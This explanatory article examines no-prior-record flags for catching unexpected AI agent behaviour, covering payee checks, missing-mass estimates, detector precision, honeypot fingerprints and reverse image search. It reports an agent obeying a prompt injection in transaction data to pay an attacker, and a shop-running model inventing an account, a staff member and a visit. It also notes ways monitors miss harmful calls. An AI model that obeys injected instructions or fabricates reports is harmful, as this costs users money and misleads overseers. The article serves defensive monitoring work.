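# Absence of provenance as an anomaly signal for detecting unexpected AI behaviour

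## What counts as having no prior record?

Provenance is an item's traceable history: where it came from, when it first appeared and what it was made from. People who monitor AI systems sometimes treat a missing history as a warning sign. For example, a reverse image search may find no earlier copy of a picture, a package registry may have no entry for a software library that a model recommended, or an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as email or a payment service) may do something that its logs don't show. The resulting alert, a no-prior-record flag, is meant to catch unexpected behaviour, meaning an output or action that the developer or user did not intend and would want to know about.

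Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills sends €4,000 to an account number that appears in none of the company's earlier payments. The number may be an error. A similar error occurred in 2025, when Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. For a time, the model told customers to pay into an account on Venmo, a payment app, that it had hallucinated, meaning it had produced the account without any source.

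The payment may also be a theft. An agent reads invoices and bank statements as text, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique known as prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment for such attacks. In its banking part, a typical user asks the agent to pay a December bill, while a typical attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces one run from that environment. The user asked what a New Year's gift cost, and the transaction history contained an instruction to send money to an unknown account. The undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B, sent the money and then correctly answered 200 dollars. In *GreyZone* (2026), a banking assistant selected the wrong payee for an invoice with a planted note, but then asked the user for confirmation, as its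 instructions required. People fall for similar tricks. In *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, describes fraudsters who keep the name of a payee the victim knows but substitute their own account number.

The ordinary explanation for a payment to an unknown account is a new supplier. In *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level*, Reisch, Borsos and Thurner (2025) used Hungarian tax records to track supply links between companies across the whole economy. Between 2015 and 2017, on average, 55% of the links in one year were gone the next, and new links equal to 61% of the previous year's total formed. Even in the more stable part of the network, more than a fifth of links disappeared within a year. A company with similar turnover will regularly pay unknown accounts.

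### The record, the match rule and the response

Every check of this kind has three parts. The record is the stored data that the check searches, here the company's payment log. The match rule decides whether a new item counts as the same as something in the record, here by comparing account numbers digit for digit. The response is what the system does when it finds no match, such as blocking the payment, asking a person, or noting the miss in a file without anyone reviewing it. Changing any one of these parts can change the outcome. If the match rule compared payee names instead of account numbers, the fraud that Latvijas Banka describes would pass as a payment to a known payee.

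Banks in the euro area now run a check with the same three parts on ordinary transfers. They have had to offer this check, called Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025, and the Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* (2025) sets out the steps. The payer enters a name and an account number. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank, which compares them with its own customer data and returns one of four answers: match, close match, no match, or check not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name that belongs to the account. After no match, the payer sees a warning that the money may reach someone else. The payer then decides whether to go ahead. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee go-live* (2026) points out that a company can either authorise the payment and accept possible liability, or hold it while somebody investigates, which takes staff time.

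The record in this case is the bank's customer file, which contains nothing about the payer's past payments. A supplier can therefore get a clean match even if the company has never used it, or fail after twenty years of business with the company.

### Four kinds of absence

So "no record" means different things in the company's log and the bank's file. Two other meanings are common in work on AI.

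| Kind of absence | What the check searches | In the payment case | In other AI settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier copy | A collection of past items | No earlier invoice has this text | An image search finds no older version of a picture |
| No signed credential | The item itself, for a valid signature | The invoice file has no digital signature | A photo lacks a content credential: cryptographically signed metadata stating how a file was made and edited |
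| No entry in a register that should list the item | A list that aims to be complete | The payee's bank has no such account under that name | No register lists a citation or a software package |
| No similar past behaviour | A log of earlier actions | The agent has never paid this account, or any like it | An agent calls a tool for the first time |

Some missing records should be more surprising than others. A photograph taken this morning should have no earlier copy. An unsigned invoice may only mean that the supplier does not sign invoices. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists signatures as one of several ways to check a document, along with hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file), metadata and certificates. A missing register entry is more surprising, because a genuine item is supposed to be in the register. In the shop experiment that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, the model reported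 a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there, and checking a staff list would have exposed the invention immediately.

A successful lookup also proves little, as another example from the same shop shows. The model claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace to sign a contract. That address is well documented, but only as the home of the Simpsons, a fictional family.

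One payment can give different results on different checks. An honest new supplier is missing from the company's log but present in the bank's file. If the account number has been swapped, the log contains the payee's name but not the number, and the bank should report that the name and number don't match. An alert that reads only "no prior record" omits these differences.

### Misses that come from the check itself

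A lookup can also fail because the record is incomplete, even though the item has a history. Sparkasse, an Austrian bank, tells its customers that a payee check may return nothing because the recipient's bank has not registered for the service, the money is going to a savings account, or the service is down. The gap in the Hungarian tax data is larger. The data include a supply link only above a reporting threshold, which fell in 2018 and again in 2020. The average number of links active in a month rose from 127,274 to 378,037 and then to 3,669,802, because the earlier data had left out most of the small links. Some of the "new" links of 2015 to 2017 may also be old relationships that had just grown past the threshold.

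In other cases a poor match rule misses a sound record. The Euro Banking Association gives the example of "ABC Ltd" failing to match "ABC Limited". Companies also trade under several names, and long names are cut off because one payment format allows 140 characters and another 70. Cazenave and Hollette report in *Verification of Payee* that payers sometimes miss a perfect match even when they copy the name from an official bank document. Across the transfers they observed in December and January, 66% got a match, 13% a near match, 19% no match and 2% no answer.

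Loosening the rule reduces such misses, but it also lets through impostors with similar names. Deutsche Bank describes its algorithm as a balance between protection against fraud and tolerance for typing errors and abbreviations. Distinguishing "found nothing" from "could not look" is easier. The payee check does this, though both results lead to much the same warning. The Euro Banking Association cautions that customers who regularly see mismatches over trivial differences may start to ignore every warning.

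### New is not the same as harmful

Even with a complete record and a good match rule, a miss shows only that something is new, not whether it is harmful. In Anthropic's shop, some new things were harmful and others harmless, and the same was true of things already on record.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Seen before | Ordering more stock when products run low | Offering discount codes again, days after announcing an end to them |
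| Not seen before | Finding two sellers of Dutch goods for a customer who wanted Chocomel, a chocolate milk | Telling customers to pay into a hallucinated account |

A no-prior-record flag fires on the bottom row. It would have caught the hallucinated account, but it would also have flagged the chocolate milk. The model had given out so many discount codes that one more looked ordinary, so the flag would have missed them, even though they were among the reasons the shop lost money.

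The match rule determines which row an action falls in. The shop's model reached its customers through the chat service Slack. If the log records only the name of each tool, the message with the false account details looks like any other Slack message, and the search for Dutch suppliers looks like any other web search, so all four actions fall in the top row. If the rule compares the full text of every message, nearly every action falls in the bottom row. Neither rule changes which actions are harmful. Experiments on agents' logs are needed to show how well agent detectors handle this.

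### Novelty, anomaly and out-of-distribution

Researchers use several terms for data that is unlike what came before. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. In their notation, p⁺ is the probability density of normal data, and x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small threshold. They also distinguish anomalies, in a narrower sense, from outliers and novelties, using cats as the normal data. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different source. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a cat. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, and the right reaction is to update the idea of what is normal. Ruff and colleagues don't maintain the distinction, since the methods for finding all three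 are essentially the same. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) draws a similar distinction with horses and zebras, and notes that some studies use the terms interchangeably.

The distinction between a novelty and an anomaly is useful for monitoring AI because the words imply different reactions. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), novelty detection usually treats a new item as material to learn from, not as erroneous, fraudulent or malicious. A new supplier is a novelty in this sense. An anomaly need not contain anything new. If the agent pays the usual rent to the usual landlord twice in one day, the account, amount and tool are all familiar, but somebody should still look into it.

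The zero count behind a no-prior-record flag is also a cruder test than low probability. Any particular new supplier is unlikely to appear this month, but the chance that some new supplier appears may be high. (The missing mass, the probability that the next normal item is of a kind absent from the record, measures exactly this.)

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to determine whether an input comes from the same source of data as the model's training examples. An aeroplane is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) stress that a strange input may still come from the same source if it belongs to a part with few examples, as the LaPerm, a rare cat breed, does.

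### Measuring a detector

Deciding whether a flag is worth having requires counts. In this invented example, an agent makes 10,000 payments, and 20 of them are unexpected behaviour, either errors or thefts.

| | Unexpected | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

- The base rate is how common the sought behaviour is among all items: 20 / 10,000 = 0.2%.
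- Recall is the share of the sought items that the detector flags: 16 / 20 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags: 499 / 9,980 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the check was looking for: 16 / 515 = 3.1%.

A detector that catches 80% of the trouble and bothers only 5% of normal payments sounds decent, yet about 97 of every 100 flags are false. The cause is the base rate. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

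precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

If 2,000 of the 10,000 payments were unexpected, the same detector would flag 1,600 of them and 400 normal ones, so its precision would be 80%. At the original base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.16% for half the flags to be genuine. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting break-ins to computer systems.

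Actual base rates for payment fraud are lower still. FF News' *Open Banking Fraud Remains Significantly Lower Than Industry Average* gives an industry average of 0.045% of transactions for the first half of 2025, from a report by Open Banking Limited. Cazenave and Hollette report no match for 19% of transfers, so if every fraud had produced a "no match", about one such answer in 420 would have pointed to fraud. This is only a rough ceiling, because the two figures describe different sets of payments. It also covers only fraud, and the payee check is meant to catch honest mistakes as well, so the check's precision depends on which of these one is looking for. In a survey that Latvijas Banka cites, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped to prevent an incorrect transfer.

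Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and a person picks the threshold for raising a flag. AUROC evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random target item scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two unexpected payments score 9 and 6, and three normal ones score 7, 3 and 2. The unexpected payment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one unexpected and one normal payment, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

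FPR95 does fix a threshold, at the point where the detector accepts 95% of one class, and gives the error rate on the other, so its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. Yang and colleagues treat normal items as the positive class when they explain how to evaluate anomaly detectors. On that convention, FPR95 is the share of unexpected items the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal items. The detector in the table is at this threshold because it flags 5% of normal payments. It misses 4 of the 20 unexpected payments, so its FPR95 is 20%. With the classes reversed, FPR95 would be the share of normal payments flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the unexpected ones, which can't be calculated from the table. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes the base rate into account, so a detector can score well on either and still have a precision of 3%.

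## How often will ordinary activity have no prior record?

The 5% false-positive rate in the invented table of payments was an assumption. A company can use its own log to estimate the rate for a no-prior-record flag with an exact match rule before switching the flag on.

Suppose normal activity produces an item of kind x with probability p(x), and the record holds earlier normal items. The flag fires on a normal item exactly when the record contains nothing of that kind, so

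false-positive rate = sum of p(x) over every kind x absent from the record.

That sum is the missing mass. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give an example with four kinds of item, a, b, c and d. If the record is b, c, b, the missing mass is p(a) + p(d). This is hard to estimate because neither a nor d has occurred, so nobody has data on how likely they are.

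### Counting what occurred once

Alan Turing found a way around this during his wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations.

In the record b, c, b, only c occurs once, so the estimate is 1/3. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a straightforward justification for the formula, but Good later forgot its details and nobody has recovered it.

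*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) gives a simple explanation of why the estimate works. Each item in the log is removed in turn, treated as if it had just arrived, and looked up among the rest. The lookup fails only if the item was the only one of its kind, so the share of failed lookups is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of items in the log.

A kind with probability p occurs exactly once in n independent draws with probability n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that a kind is absent from the first n − 1 draws and appears on the next. The sum is therefore exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, an identity that *Forking* (2026) uses to study how language models continue a text. The real log has n items, one more than n − 1, and Rajaraman and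 colleagues cite a proof that the resulting bias is at most 1/n.

Now take an invented log of 100,000 tool calls by a company's agents. The match rule compares signatures, where a signature is the name of the tool together with all its arguments. Suppose 2,000 signatures occur exactly once. The estimate is 2,000 / 100,000 = 2%, so at 50,000 calls a day the flag would raise about 1,000 false alerts. (The number is a little lower if each new signature joins the record after its first alert, because repeats later in the day then pass.)

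The bias in this example is at most 0.001 percentage points, which is negligible. Chance variation matters more. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proved that the mean squared error is at most about 0.608/n for any distribution, ignoring much smaller terms. With 100,000 calls, that is a typical error of 0.25 percentage points in the worst case. For a particular log it can be far smaller. If N₁ kinds occur once and N₂ occur twice, then

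mean squared error ≈ [2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)] / n.

With N₁ = 2,000 and, say, N₂ = 600, the typical error is 0.06 percentage points, or about 30 alerts a day either way.

### How much a single alert says

Suppose 5 of the 50,000 daily calls are harmful and 4 of those (80%) have a new signature. The flag then raises roughly 1,004 alerts, of which 4 are true, so its precision is 0.4%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that shows where the problem lies:

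odds that a flagged call is harmful = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio,

likelihood ratio = P(new | harmful) / P(new | normal) = 0.80 / 0.02 = 40.

Before an alert, the odds of harm are 5 to 49,995, or about 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 40 gives 1 to 250, which is again a probability of about 0.4%. The alert makes harm about forty times as likely, but still very unlikely.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the missing mass, which is 2% here. Even if every harmful call were new, the ratio would be only 1 / 0.02 = 50, so catching more of the harmful calls would barely help. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the ratio would have to be about 10,000. If 80% of harmful calls are new, the missing mass would have to fall to 0.008%, or four false alerts a day.

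### Coarser match rules

Comparing fewer details of each call is one way to get closer to that. Suppose the match rule compares only tool names, and 20 names occur exactly once in the same log. The estimated missing mass drops to 0.02%. But a harmful call can easily use a familiar tool with a bad argument, such as the payment tool with a thief's account number, so perhaps only 1 of the 5 harmful calls now counts as new.

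| | Name and arguments | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures seen once | 2,000 | 20 |
| Estimated missing mass | 2% | 0.02% |
| False alerts a day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmful calls flagged, out of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 9% |

The coarser rule's precision is more than twenty times higher, but it misses four harmful calls a day instead of one. At five minutes per alert, the finer rule would require about 83 hours of review a day and the coarser one less than an hour. Few companies would pay for that much review, although a company whose agents can move large sums might want a rule between the two.

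The estimate for the coarser rule also has a large error relative to its size. If 8 tool names occur twice, the error formula gives about 0.006 percentage points, nearly a third of the estimate. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, show that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the missing mass without assumptions about how common the rare kinds are. A forecast of ten false alerts a day should have a proportionally wider margin of error than a forecast of a thousand.

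Matching on tool names alone seems to discard too much information, judging by logs of real coding agents. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, the three most popular tools account for over 80% of calls by Claude and 95% of calls by OpenAI's Codex. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million calls by cloud agents on GitHub, a site for sharing code. File operations make up 39.9% of them and shell tools, which run typed commands, 37.4%. Listing a folder and deleting it may go through the same shell tool, so the tool's name wouldn't distinguish them.

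At the other extreme, exact matching can leave most calls without a precedent. The best measurements come from engineers who save time by caching, which means storing a tool call's result and reusing it when the same call recurs. A call that misses the cache is one that exact matching would flag as having no prior record. Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCaching*, found that over 40% of tool calls in a movie-recommendation dataset were repeats, so somewhat under 60% were not.

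*TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a call normally counts as a match only if the agent's whole sequence of calls up to that point has occurred before. The cache was tested during training, when a model attempts the same tasks repeatedly. On terminal tasks, the smaller of two models made up to 80 attempts at each task, yet on average only 14% to 20% of its calls matched. The average was 33% for database queries and 64% for questions about videos, where the rule was looser because the cache skipped calls that do not alter the agent's working environment. Compared with these figures, the invented 2% looks optimistic, and probably only a narrow, repetitive job would achieve it with full arguments.

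### Matching on what an action is for

A third option is to compare the purpose of each step instead of its text. Boffa, Drago and colleagues (2024) tried this in *LogPrécis* on attacks against honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to be attacked. They trained a language model to label every word of an attacker's shell session with a tactic, such as "Discovery" for looking around the system or "Persistence" for securing a way back in. The sequence of labels is the session's fingerprint. For example, if an attacker downloads a program, runs it and deletes it, the fingerprint might be five "Execution" labels followed by three "Defence Evasion" labels. Changing the program's name or download address should not change the fingerprint.

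The effect on novelty is large:

| | PoliTO honeypots, 2021–2023 | Cyberlab honeypots, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sessions | 160,475 | 233,047 |
| Distinct fingerprints | 1,259 | 1,673 |
| New sessions a day, as reported | Hundreds, sometimes thousands | Some thousands |
| New fingerprints a day, as reported | About 5–10 | Some tens |

The reported daily figures seem to describe busier days than average. PoliTO's totals average about 240 new sessions and two new fingerprints a day over roughly 22 months. Cyberlab's average about 780 new sessions and six new fingerprints a day over ten months. Excluding any time the honeypots were offline would raise these averages. In both sets of figures, new sessions outnumber new fingerprints by roughly a hundred to one.

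The coarser rule still detected at least one real change. On 9 December 2022, the PoliTO honeypots recorded about 70 new fingerprints, 68 of which involved the word "lockr", which had not appeared in any earlier session. Outside reports described this attack in April and May 2023. The raw sessions had 1,357 new items that day, but this stood out less because hundreds or thousands of new items were routine.

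All of this traffic was hostile, so the counts don't measure the false-positive rate on normal work. They show only how much a match rule can reduce the number of items that count as new. The labelling also introduces errors. In tests, the model reproduced the experts' full sequence of tactics for 67% of sessions, so some "new" fingerprints may be old attacks with a mislabelled word. The method can also miss new attacks because, as Boffa and colleagues acknowledge, quite different attacks can share a fingerprint and an attacker could deliberately imitate a familiar one.

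### Why longer logs help less than one might hope

When the list of possible kinds is short, false alerts become rarer as the log grows. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) show in *The Missing Mass Problem* that the expected missing mass is at most k/(e·n) for k possible kinds and a log of n items, where n is larger than k and e ≈ 2.718. For 200 tool names and 100,000 calls, this bound is about 0.07%, however unevenly the agents use the tools.

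Full commands have no such list, because file names, search terms and messages can vary without end. If 22,000 different commands each have a probability of one in a million, a log of 100,000 calls will probably lack any given one of them, and the absent ones will together make up about 2% of future calls. With a log ten times as long, the absent ones would still make up about 0.8%. There may also be millions of even rarer commands. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because its many rare kinds add up to a substantial share of the total. Berend and Kontorovich prove that, for an unlimited number of kinds, the expected missing mass goes to zero as the log grows, but that there is no general limit on how slowly.

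Power laws are the standard example, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) analyses a family of distributions that includes them. If the j-th most common kind has a probability proportional to j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1, the missing mass after n observations shrinks in proportion to n^(α−1). In large logs, α is easy to estimate because it is roughly the share of distinct kinds that occur only once. Boffa and colleagues report that about 64% of words in ordinary shell sessions occur only once, against 90% in attack logs, where attackers insert random strings. If both followed a power law, halving the missing mass would require a log about seven times as long for ordinary sessions and about a thousand times as long for attacks. These figures are for words, and whole commands should repeat less often than the words in them.

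Google's search engine has one of the largest logs of human activity, yet Google says that 15% of the billions of searches it handles each day are new. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) recounts that the figure was 25% in 2007 and 15% in 2013, and that Google was still giving the same rounded figure of 15% in 2022. One reason new searches remain common is that searches have a heavy tail. Another is that people search for events and products that did not exist the year before, which older data cannot cover.

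### Bursts and changes

Good–Turing assumes that every item is an independent draw from a source that stays the same. Agents' logs violate both halves of this assumption.

Calls come in bursts because an agent is likely to repeat a command it has just tried. If an agent ran every new command twice, once to do the job and once to check the result, no signature would occur exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero even though new commands kept arriving. Pananjady and colleagues analyse a source that usually repeats its last item and otherwise picks at random from a very large list. If it repeats itself 90% of the time, the Good–Turing estimate averages at most 10%, while a random pick from the list would be new at least 75% of the time, and more data does not remove this error.

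Their remedy is to leave out the item being tested along with a window of neighbouring items wide enough for the dependence to fade. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (2025) extends this type of estimate to a broader class of dependent sequences. In an agent's log, the obvious window is the whole session, so a call counts as new if no other session contains its signature. Sessions in *AgentLogs* average 45.6 calls, so 100,000 calls would come from only about 2,200 sessions, and an error margin that treats every call as independent is too narrow.

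Changes in the source are harder to correct for, because the old log contains no information about them. A new supplier, employee or tool brings signatures that could not have occurred before. Zhai and colleagues observe that the popularity of tools and the habits of users shift rapidly. Replacing the model can introduce even more unmatched signatures. If the new model writes file paths in full where the old one abbreviated them, every file operation gets a new signature. With file operations at 40% of calls, as in *AgentLogs*, and a fixed record, about 20,000 of the 50,000 daily calls would lack a match on the first day, while the estimate from the old log would still be 2%.

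Measured differences between models are smaller. On the easier terminal tasks, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues matched 25% of calls from a model with 14 billion parameters and 20% from one with 4 billion, although the larger model had half as many attempts to match against. They attribute this to larger models' tendency to repeat their calls. A single estimate for a log that pools several models hides such differences, because it mostly describes the common models. In *AgentLogs*, Claude models ran 56.4% of sessions and GPT models 17.5%, while Gemini, Kimi and Grok each ran 0.1% or less. Calls from the rare models will probably cause far more than their share of false alerts.

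Changes to the recording equipment can also affect how often new activity appears. New fingerprints began to appear faster when the operators of the Cyberlab honeypots upgraded their software in November 2019 and made some of the decoys more interactive. So a jump in new fingerprints may come from a new attack, as with "lockr", or from a software update.

A company can catch much of this by testing the flag on later data. It freezes the record on a Sunday night, counts how many of the following week's calls have no match, and compares the result with the Good–Turing estimate. Harmful calls are too few to distort the count much. If the estimate was 2% but 6% of the week's calls have no match, the estimate was too low or the source has changed, and the company should expect 3,000 false alerts a day until the record includes the missing activity.

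## What does it mean when a reverse image search finds nothing?

A company can test a flag on its own log because it holds the whole log, but someone checking a picture online relies on a search engine's index and can't see what is missing from it. A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture on the web. Fact-checkers have used it for years, mostly to catch old photos that people pass off as new. Now that AI tools can produce convincing pictures, some guides also recommend treating a picture as possibly fake if the search finds nothing.

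### From picture to match

The search starts by reducing the picture to a short code. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes the code as a digital fingerprint of the picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of squares, removes the colour, and produces 64 bits by writing a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the rest. The engine compares this code with the codes in its index, keeps those that are close enough, and ranks them.

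Two codes count as "close enough" if the number of bits that differ is within a set threshold. Suppose saving a photo at lower quality flips 3 of the 64 bits in its code. An engine that allows up to 10 differing bits will still find the copy. Two random codes differ by 10 bits or fewer only about once in 100 million comparisons, but in an index of ten billion pictures that means about 100 false matches per search. Lowering the threshold to 4 bits would remove nearly all of them, but it would also miss more of the copies that somebody has trimmed, brightened or covered with a caption. Commercial engines use richer codes but face the same trade-off.

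Search engines also use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. This lets an engine match two photos of the same bridge taken from different angles, which it could not do with the 64-bit code.

Google shows reverse image search results on separate pages. "Exact Matches" lists pictures that are identical or nearly identical to the query, while "Visual Matches" lists pictures that look similar (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *From Verification to Amplification*). Only the "Exact Matches" page is relevant to a no-prior-record flag, because a picture with no earlier copy can still have many lookalikes.

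### Pictures that the search misses

Hunter (2026), in *No Exact Matches Found*, describes a test with a photo from Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens returned no exact matches and suggested that the photo might be unique or not yet widely shared. The Russian search engine Yandex found the same file in three sizes on several websites. Google's suggestion was wrong, but a user who had stopped there would have had no reason to doubt it. The test used only one photo, from a region where Yandex probably has an advantage, so we can't estimate from it how often Google misses existing copies.

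A search can miss an existing copy for several reasons. Jhaveri (2026) points out in *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine* that public engines cover only openly indexable websites. They can't find pictures in private chats, behind logins, or on pages they haven't visited yet. Heavy cropping can also make a copy too different from the original for the engine to match. Engines also differ in what they collect. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, runs every search on more than one engine and finds Yandex very good for pictures posted in Russia.

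Video adds another difficulty because the user has to search for still frames. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) recommends an Amnesty International tool that extracts a YouTube video's thumbnails (four in the guide's example) and searches for each. The search may miss an earlier copy of the video if its thumbnails are different. BBC Verify searches for several frames from each video.

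Even a perfect search engine would miss some old pictures. BBC Verify notes that old footage may never have been online before, in which case it will look new.

### What an earlier copy proves

A video posted on X on 19 October 2025, during a ceasefire in Gaza, showed masked men beating and shooting a bound man. The caption read "This is Gaza. This is Hamas", and the video gathered more than 700,000 views. BBC Verify searched for one frame and found the same video in a post from 3 October 2024. The video was therefore at least a year old, although the team could not identify the victim or the gunmen.

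A single hit is enough in a case like this, even if the engine missed many other copies, because a video can't be online before the event it shows. The search also works on many altered pictures. The German broadcaster DW explains in its fact-checking advice that manipulated images are often made from an older, authentic picture, which the search can find.

A search that finds nothing can't prove that a photo is original, because the engine may have missed an earlier copy. Fact-checkers have still treated it as mild evidence of originality. A photo checklist by First Draft (2017), an organisation that trained journalists in verification, has a five-step scale for whether a photo is the original. The worst result is finding identical photos from before the event, and the best is speaking to the person who sent the photo. Finding no other versions, together with basic checks of shadows and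 reflections, is in the middle.

BBC Verify uses misses in much the same way. On 20 October 2025 it reported that reverse searches had confirmed two videos were new, one showing a fire at a chemical plant in China and the other a fire at a Ukrainian coal mine. "Confirmed" slightly overstates what the searches alone can show, but the team also matched buildings in both videos with satellite images, and local authorities or the mine's owner acknowledged the incidents.

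In a harder case the same week, posts on X claimed that aerial footage of Boston's "No Kings" protest against President Trump on 18 October was from 2017. BBC Verify searched for several frames and found copies only from after the protest. That is decent evidence against the claim, because striking footage of a huge crowd would probably have left some trace in eight years. *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* (Jacobson and Tuquero, 2025) gives better evidence: four Boston-area television stations and one in New Hampshire broadcast similar views on the day of the protest.

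Another video seemed to show a night-time "No Kings" protest in the United Kingdom, with people forming the words in lights. Here too a reverse search found nothing, but Black Dot Research's *Does this video show footage from a “No Kings” protest* listed this among the signs that AI had made the video. The clip also carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, and lasted about eight seconds, Veo's usual limit at the time.

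So fact-checkers used a search that found nothing to support opposite verdicts on two videos about the same day of protest. Both uses are defensible, because they were checking whether the footage was old in the Boston case and whether the event had happened at all in the British case.

### Is a miss a warning sign?

*How to spot AI-generated images*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, says that if a picture appears only on social media and no reliable news website has published it, this may be a clue that it isn't real. Online Tech Tips' *How to Spot Fake AI Images in 2026* goes further, calling zero results a red flag whenever a picture is presented as showing a real event.

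These rules can give different results. A fake with thousands of copies on social media but none on news sites passes the blunt rule and fails Full Fact's. In effect, Full Fact treats news websites as a register that should list any picture of an important event.

An empty result fits an authentic original photo as well as a newly generated image, according to The OSINTion's *OSINT Techniques for Verifying AI-Generated Media*, a guide for investigators who work with public sources. A photo that an eyewitness took ten minutes ago, for example, would return no matches. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested AI models for the investigative group Bellingcat on 52 photos that had never been online, so a rule that treats zero results as suspicious would have flagged all of them.

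The likelihood ratio from the company's log applies here as well, with fakes in place of harmful calls and genuine pictures in place of normal ones. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Situation | AI-generated pictures with no match | Genuine pictures with no match | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour, picture supposedly from an eyewitness | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Two days later, picture supposedly from a news agency | 40% | 5% | 8 |

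Suppose that one in five of the pictures is fake. In the first hour, a search that finds nothing leaves that probability at 20%. For the supposed agency photo, the same result multiplies the odds of a fake by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. Agencies sell their photos to many outlets, so a genuine one should have left copies within two days.

The second calculation depends heavily on the search engine. If the engine also missed 40% of genuine agency photos, the likelihood ratio would return to 1.

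Fakes get copied too, so the table assumes that only 40% of them have no match after two days. Finding a copy can expose a fake more convincingly than finding nothing. A guide on the website of CEDMO, a fact-checking network, gives the example of pictures from March 2023 that supposedly showed police arresting Donald Trump. A Google search for one of them led to a post by Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, who explained that he had made the series with an AI tool.

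Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (2025) describes a similar case. A viral picture appeared to show masked men with axes in a hospital, supposedly in Birmingham. Google's image search labelled it "Made with Google AI" because it contained a hidden watermark.

### What searches return for known fakes

Lin and colleagues measured what people find when they search for misleading pictures on Google. They collected 95 such pictures from eleven American fact-checking websites between 19 August and 1 September 2024. Some were AI-generated, some were edited photos, and others were genuine photos with false captions. Computers in three parts of the United States searched for each picture seven times, from one day to 15 days after the fact-check appeared. The researchers compared the 34,486 top-ranked results with the original fact-checks.

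| Type of result | Exact Matches | Visual Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the falsehood | 37.2% | 10.9% |
| Debunked it | 27.7% | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant | 32.1% | 78.9% |
| Other relevant information | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Pages debunking the falsehood outnumbered pages repeating it only in the first search result. Among exact matches, 41.7% of first results debunked the falsehood and 37.1% repeated it, but by the tenth result the share debunking it had fallen to 17.4%. A user who takes many copies as a sign of authenticity would often be misled.

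The figures probably understate how useful the search is for tracing a photo's history, because a page counted as relevant only if it showed the same picture and concerned the same issue as the fact-check. If somebody relabels a 2017 crowd photo as a 2024 rally, a fact-checker hopes to find the original 2017 news report, but that report would seem to count as irrelevant because it is about a different issue.

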